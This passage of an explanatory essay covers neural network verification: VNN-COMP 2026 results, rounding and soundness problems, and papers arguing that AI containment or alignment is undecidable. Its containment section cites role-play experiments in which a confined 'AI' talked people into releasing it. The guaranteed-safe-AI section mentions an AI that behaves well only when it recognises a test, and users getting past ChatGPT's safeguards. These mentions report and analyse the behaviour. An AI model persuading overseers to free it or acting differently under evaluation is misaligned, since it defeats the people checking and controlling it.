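Much of this speed comes from hardware. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that computing the bounds for thousands of cases reduces to large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do in parallel. For networks that control machines, α,β-CROWN can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. It can handle tens of thousands of these smaller regions at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier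 alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs verifiers on equal-cost hardware every year. An instance is one network with one specification and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100.

The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and 13 verifiers took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the top four:

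| Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |

The 94% is the share of benchmark instances that α,β-CROWN solved, and its success rate on the networks people use could be different. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, which classifies sentences with networks of only 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. But some benchmarks leave out easy instances on purpose. On one that its proposer built to be difficult, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60.

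Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It combines known methods, including tuned slopes, with a GPU-based branch and bound that its developers describe as "maybe new". Bak is also one of the competition's organizers and had worked on an older verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT, with 2,575 instances solved. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so comparing the totals doesn't measure progress.

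ACAS Xu is a better measure of progress because its networks and ten properties have stayed the same. The original times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances. α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds. Part of the speedup comes from the GPU, but faster hardware alone is unlikely to explain a drop from days to seconds.

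Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, translated into networks with one hidden layer, much like the translation in the NP-completeness proof. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. This doesn't conflict with NP-completeness, since the formulas have at most 100 variables and ordinary 3SAT solvers handle much larger ones. The benchmark's main purpose is to catch bugs in verifiers, which it can do because its designer knows every correct answer in advance.

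### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

The networks in the main track range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest, an image classifier called VGG16. The competition also included two vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images. They have about 70,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 instances.

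Part of the reason is that VGG16 is made of ReLUs and other piecewise linear parts, whereas transformers multiply computed values by each other and apply softmax. A verifier has to relax these operations too, and no finite number of splits makes them exactly linear.

The specifications also differ. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most ReLUs stay in the same state. The transformer properties let all 3,072 input values change slightly, and the benchmark excludes instances that a simple CROWN-like method easily proves. The time limit was 100 seconds for each transformer instance and averaged 20 minutes for VGG16. The contrast shows that a huge network can be easier to verify than a tiny one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

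Katz and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the size of the input region. For one ACAS Xu network and one starting point, they asked whether the advice stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. Reluplex proved this in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but took 4 hours for δ = 0.1. In a larger region, more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

Training can also affect how often a verifier times out. Ladner and colleagues list two image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained to withstand small changes to an image and the other to withstand changes four times as large. Each was tested on changes of the size it was trained for, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN timed out on 14% of the properties for the first network and 1% for the second. But the second network was less accurate, classifying 58% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 85% for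 the first.

### Rounding errors and wrong answers

The proofs that these methods are sound assume exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each step. Katz and colleagues chose floating-point arithmetic for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps and recalculated its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded 10^−6. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

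Ordinary bugs can also make verifiers give wrong answers. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer, counting both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark proposed by its own team that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

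A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because it is penalized only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but SobolBox got credit for 204 of them and only two penalties.

The vision transformer benchmark has the same weakness. The verifier ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, far more than α,β-CROWN. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they found counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT's answers may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

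Rounding makes even counterexamples disputable. In 2025, the organizers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. They therefore published a second ranking that accepted a counterexample if its output came within 10^−6 of violating the property. In that ranking, the number of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for the verifier SobolBox and from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV. The tolerance had changed what counted as a violation. If a network's output never exceeds 1, the property y ≤ 1 is true, but with the tolerance an output of exactly 1 can count as a violation.

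Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any reported proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10^−4, the verifier that found the counterexample gets full points, but no other verifier loses points. Ladner and colleagues note that the reference run also involves rounding, so results in borderline cases still depend on the chosen software and hardware.

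### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof of its result, so that users don't have to trust the verifier itself. Marabou's proofs are trees that follow the splits of its search. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the branches cover every case, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. Bounds that Marabou derived from ReLUs during the search have their own multipliers.

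This works with only some of Marabou's features, and in 2024 it didn't yet work with parallel search. The checker could also contain errors, and Wu and colleagues mention that a formally verified one is under development.

PyRAT instead accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier. VNN-COMP doesn't require checkable proofs yet, though its organizers name them as a longer-term goal.

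## Are AI systems unverifiable in principle?

Several papers use theorems about computation to argue that nobody can ever verify an advanced AI system. The theorems are correct and well established, but whether they apply to a given AI system depends on what they cover: all programs, systems of unlimited size, or one system that someone has built.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine runs a program R on an input D that describes the state of the world. A perfect safeguard would let R run on D exactly when this harms nobody, so it needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines whether running R on D would cause harm.

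No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can't harm anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a procedure that could always detect harm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof covers every program R, including programs nobody would build. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore add the assumption that a superintelligent machine can run any program it is given. The argument then needs only one machine, because the different programs can be supplied through its input D. They also reject the usual solution of verifying only a restricted class of programs, because they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs an unrestricted programming language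 and the whole world as its input.

The added assumption makes the result less interesting. A machine that carries out every program, including harmful ones, will harm people on some input, so it is clearly not safe on all inputs. But nobody can sort its inputs into harmful and harmless ones without error. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research center on existential risk, rejects the assumption because engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we hardly call people unpredictable in principle.

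The theorem also applies only to a safeguard that never allows a harmful run and never blocks a harmless one. A safeguard that blocks every run it can't prove harmless is still possible, but it would block some harmless runs too, and its usefulness depends on how many. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that a positive error rate is unavoidable, but all the errors can be false alarms.

### Rice's theorem and machines built to halt

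*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes a judge, a program that accepts or rejects any output for a given input. It defines an AI model as aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. The paper's informal proof supposes that such an algorithm, a verifier, exists, and imagines a model that runs a copy of it on the model's own code. If the verifier returns "aligned", the model produces an output that the judge rejects. If it returns "misaligned", the model produces only outputs that the judge accepts, so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

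No ReLU network can do this, because a correct verifier for ReLU networks exists. A network performs a fixed number of operations, too few to run such a verifier on itself.

Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary" and propose building AI systems that always halt, for example by adding a counter that stops them after a fixed number of steps. If the input has L bits, one can then decide alignment by running the system on all 2^L inputs and applying the judge to each output, though the system may turn out to be misaligned. They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but this requires a limit on input length too. Without that limit, even programs that always halt can have undecidable properties. For example, a function f(t) that checks whether a given program stops within t steps always halts, but whether it returns true for any t is undecidable in general.

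Their other proposal does not require verifying the model. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a fixed one that the judge accepts. Every final output therefore passes the judge's check, however large the model is. The check slows the system and discards some useful answers, and the guarantee depends entirely on the judge.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem applies to containment. The theorem covers only what a program computes, whereas what Fox calls a trait can also depend on how a machine computes it. For example, some machines have exactly n states and others don't, yet one can decide this trait by counting the states. Containment may also depend on how a machine computes. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would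 match those of a machine that never touched the secret, but anyone watching the memory could read the secret before it was erased.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle whether containment is decidable. But the halting argument of Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't need Rice's theorem, and it seems to hold under the new definition. Suppose a machine runs a program T on input I without touching the secret, then outputs the secret if T halts. This machine is contained exactly when T never halts. Fox also proves that some traits outside Rice's theorem are undecidable, and suspects that containment is undecidable as well. As evidence, Fox cites five role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI over a chat interface, talked three people into letting it out. These experiments are a reason to worry about human guards, but they have little to do with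 decidability.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to the objection that real computers are finite, which seems to defeat all of these arguments. The paper uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that finiteness doesn't make alignment verifiable.

A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a graph. A first-order sentence describes the objects using "and", "or", "not", "every object" and "some object", as in "every vertex has an edge to some other vertex". A program can check whether this holds for a given graph by going through the vertices. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures.

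The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence φ that describes a table of M's run, with one row per time step and one column per memory cell. According to φ, the first row is M's starting state, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and M halts in some row. If M halts after 1,000 steps, a table with about 1,000 rows satisfies φ, but no finite table does if M never halts. So "not φ" holds in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever.

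In the application to AI, the structures represent hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed configuration, but argues that a general AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for every configuration it might turn itself into. The theorem applies only if those configurations can be arbitrarily large. There are only finitely many configurations up to any given size, if we count those that differ only in the names of their objects as the same, so even a limit as large as all the computer memory on Earth makes the problem decidable.

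Checking one finite configuration may still take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with chess, which is finite but has too many positions to search. He also appeals to the hardness of the generalized game on N × N boards, but such results concern the game across all board sizes and don't determine how hard it is on the 8 × 8 board.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether its next update preserves safety. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because a program could keep replacing itself, with version t answering t to every question. It would never stop changing, but it would obviously never give a negative answer. An update rule that produces this sequence can satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions.

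A less trivial system could install an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita objects that any supervisor able to check a general AI must be a general AI too, which needs its own supervisor, and so on. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small program that people can verify, and it rejects invalid proofs no matter what wrote them. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about weaker supervisors assumes that they only observe the system's behavior on finitely many inputs, as in testing. Reluplex and α,β-CROWN use a network's weights, so a single calculation can cover infinitely many inputs.

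### Proofs about particular programs

CSER offers an analogy for verifying particular programs: no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published proofs that particular programs don't crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

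Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library. They show that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are about 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. Claude needed to find one proof for each entry point, not an algorithm that works for all programs. Where no proof existed, it could fix a bug.

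The proofs hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and the real machine may differ from the model. A verified program can still fail because of code its proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs to run.

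### Where undecidability can return

A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, but many AI systems run a network repeatedly. A recurrent network, for example, feeds values from each step into the next. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such networks can run any program, given exact arithmetic and no limit on the number of steps.

The trick is to store an unlimited memory in a single number. Take a stack of bits, b₁ on top, then b₂ and so on, and encode it as

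q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + (2b₃ + 1)/64 + …

A few ReLUs and weighted sums are enough to use the stack:

- Read the top bit: b₁ = ReLU(4q − 2) − ReLU(4q − 3)
- Remove the top bit: replace q with 4q − 2b₁ − 1
- Add a bit b: replace q with (q + 2b + 1)/4

A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is encoded as q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading the top bit gives 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, and removing it leaves 1/4, which encodes a single 0. Two stacks work like an unlimited tape, with one holding everything to the left of the current position and the other everything to the right. Determining whether such a network ever produces a forbidden output can therefore amount to determining whether a program halts. On real hardware this encoding soon fails, because a 32-bit number has room for at most 16 of these bits.

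Language models also run in a loop, generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adding each one to the input for the next. As Melo and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that a model will ever generate the token that ends the text, so deployed systems set a fixed limit on the number of tokens.

Even without that limit, the problem can still be decidable. Suppose the model's input is only the last C tokens of text, and it always outputs the most likely next token. With V possible tokens, there are at most V^C inputs of that length, so the model eventually stops or repeats an input and loops forever. This argument fails if the input includes all the previous text, however long, because the text then serves as unlimited memory.

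An agent that can read and write files is closer to a general computer. Turing modeled a computer as a finite table of rules with an unlimited tape, and a small ReLU network can implement the table. If the agent's external memory is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever take a forbidden action, though a proof may still exist for a particular agent.

Verification can also be undecidable for networks without loops if their inputs can be of any size. Graph neural networks, which can classify molecules, for example, accept graphs with any number of vertices. Checking a property on all graphs with up to 20 vertices, then up to 21, and so on would never finish. Researchers have proved that for a common type of network that classifies whole graphs, no algorithm can verify properties over graphs of every size.

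### What a limit costs

Limits on input size, steps and memory make all of these problems decidable. A recurrent network with 100 ReLUs that runs for at most 1,000 steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with 100,000 ReLUs. That network has up to 2^100,000 activation patterns, so verifying it may still take too long to be practical.

The same applies to whole computers. A deterministic machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so within 2^M steps it either stops or repeats a state. Simulating the machine takes only about twice its memory, since a step counter needs just M more bits. This contradicts Melo and colleagues' argument that checking a computer takes a much bigger computer, which needs a bigger one in turn. The obstacle is time. They recommend designing systems around limits of about 2^80 steps, far below the 2^1,000,000 states of a computer with a megabit of memory.

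A limited system also can't finish tasks that need more steps than its limit allows. The limit has to cover everything that persists. If an agent saves notes and restarts, a proof about one run doesn't cover the next. Similarly, a proof about each answer of a language model doesn't cover what an agent does with a thousand answers.

### What to prove about a language model

A language model with fixed weights, fixed-precision arithmetic and limits on the length of its prompts and answers is a finite object. Any property of its answers that a program can check is therefore decidable. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, too many to check one by one.

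Verifiers can cover many inputs at once, but they are far from covering every prompt a language model could receive. The best verifier in the 2026 competition failed on many instances with vision transformers of only about 70,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is 100,000 times larger. The difference in specification may matter even more. Each of those instances allowed only slight changes to one image, whereas a guarantee that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon must hold for every prompt.

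Researchers can also prove bounds on a network's average performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. They shortened the proofs by working out how the networks solve the task. A network can meet such a bound and still give some wrong answers, so this kind of proof is better suited to a calculator than to a weapons safeguard.

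A model's size doesn't matter when verifying simple properties. For example, a filter can guarantee that a trillion-parameter model's answer never contains a certain phrase, but it can't guarantee that the answer doesn't express the same idea in other words.

Properties such as honesty and harmlessness raise a harder problem, because nobody knows how to specify them formally. A statement can be false without being dishonest, so a specification of honesty would have to refer to what the model internally represents as true, and define that in terms of its activations. Proving that an AI never harms anyone requires formal definitions of harm and of causing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites proposals for both definitions but acknowledges that neither concept is easy to formalize in general.

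One workaround is to train a second network to recognize harmful answers and use it as the judge. "The judge never labels an answer as harmful" is a precise specification, and the filter described above can enforce it. But any harmful answer that the judge misses still satisfies the specification.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a software verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions.

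### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple's coauthors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

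Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that the system will face similar situations in use, and an AI that can recognize a test might behave well only during the test. They compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

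Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes that formal safety guarantees are achievable for the most serious AI threats. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. Dickson argues that these threats involve systems too complex to model accurately enough, and that even with a good model, measuring the world's current state precisely enough would be very hard.

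The aircraft networks illustrate the disagreement. Reluplex proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. This property concerns only the network, so the proof needed no world model. Whether the aircraft ever collide also depends on the sensors, the weather and the way both aircraft respond. Engineers can model those reasonably well, but a corresponding model for a chatbot would have to include what millions of people do with its answers.

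Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be inexact, but where possible it should err on the side of caution by including more outcomes than can really happen. The relaxations in α,β-CROWN work the same way and have the same weakness. A model that includes almost anything a person might do with an answer is probably accurate, but hardly any useful chatbot would count as safe under it. Such guarantees therefore look most realistic for systems with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings, and Dickson's objection is strongest for general-purpose AI.
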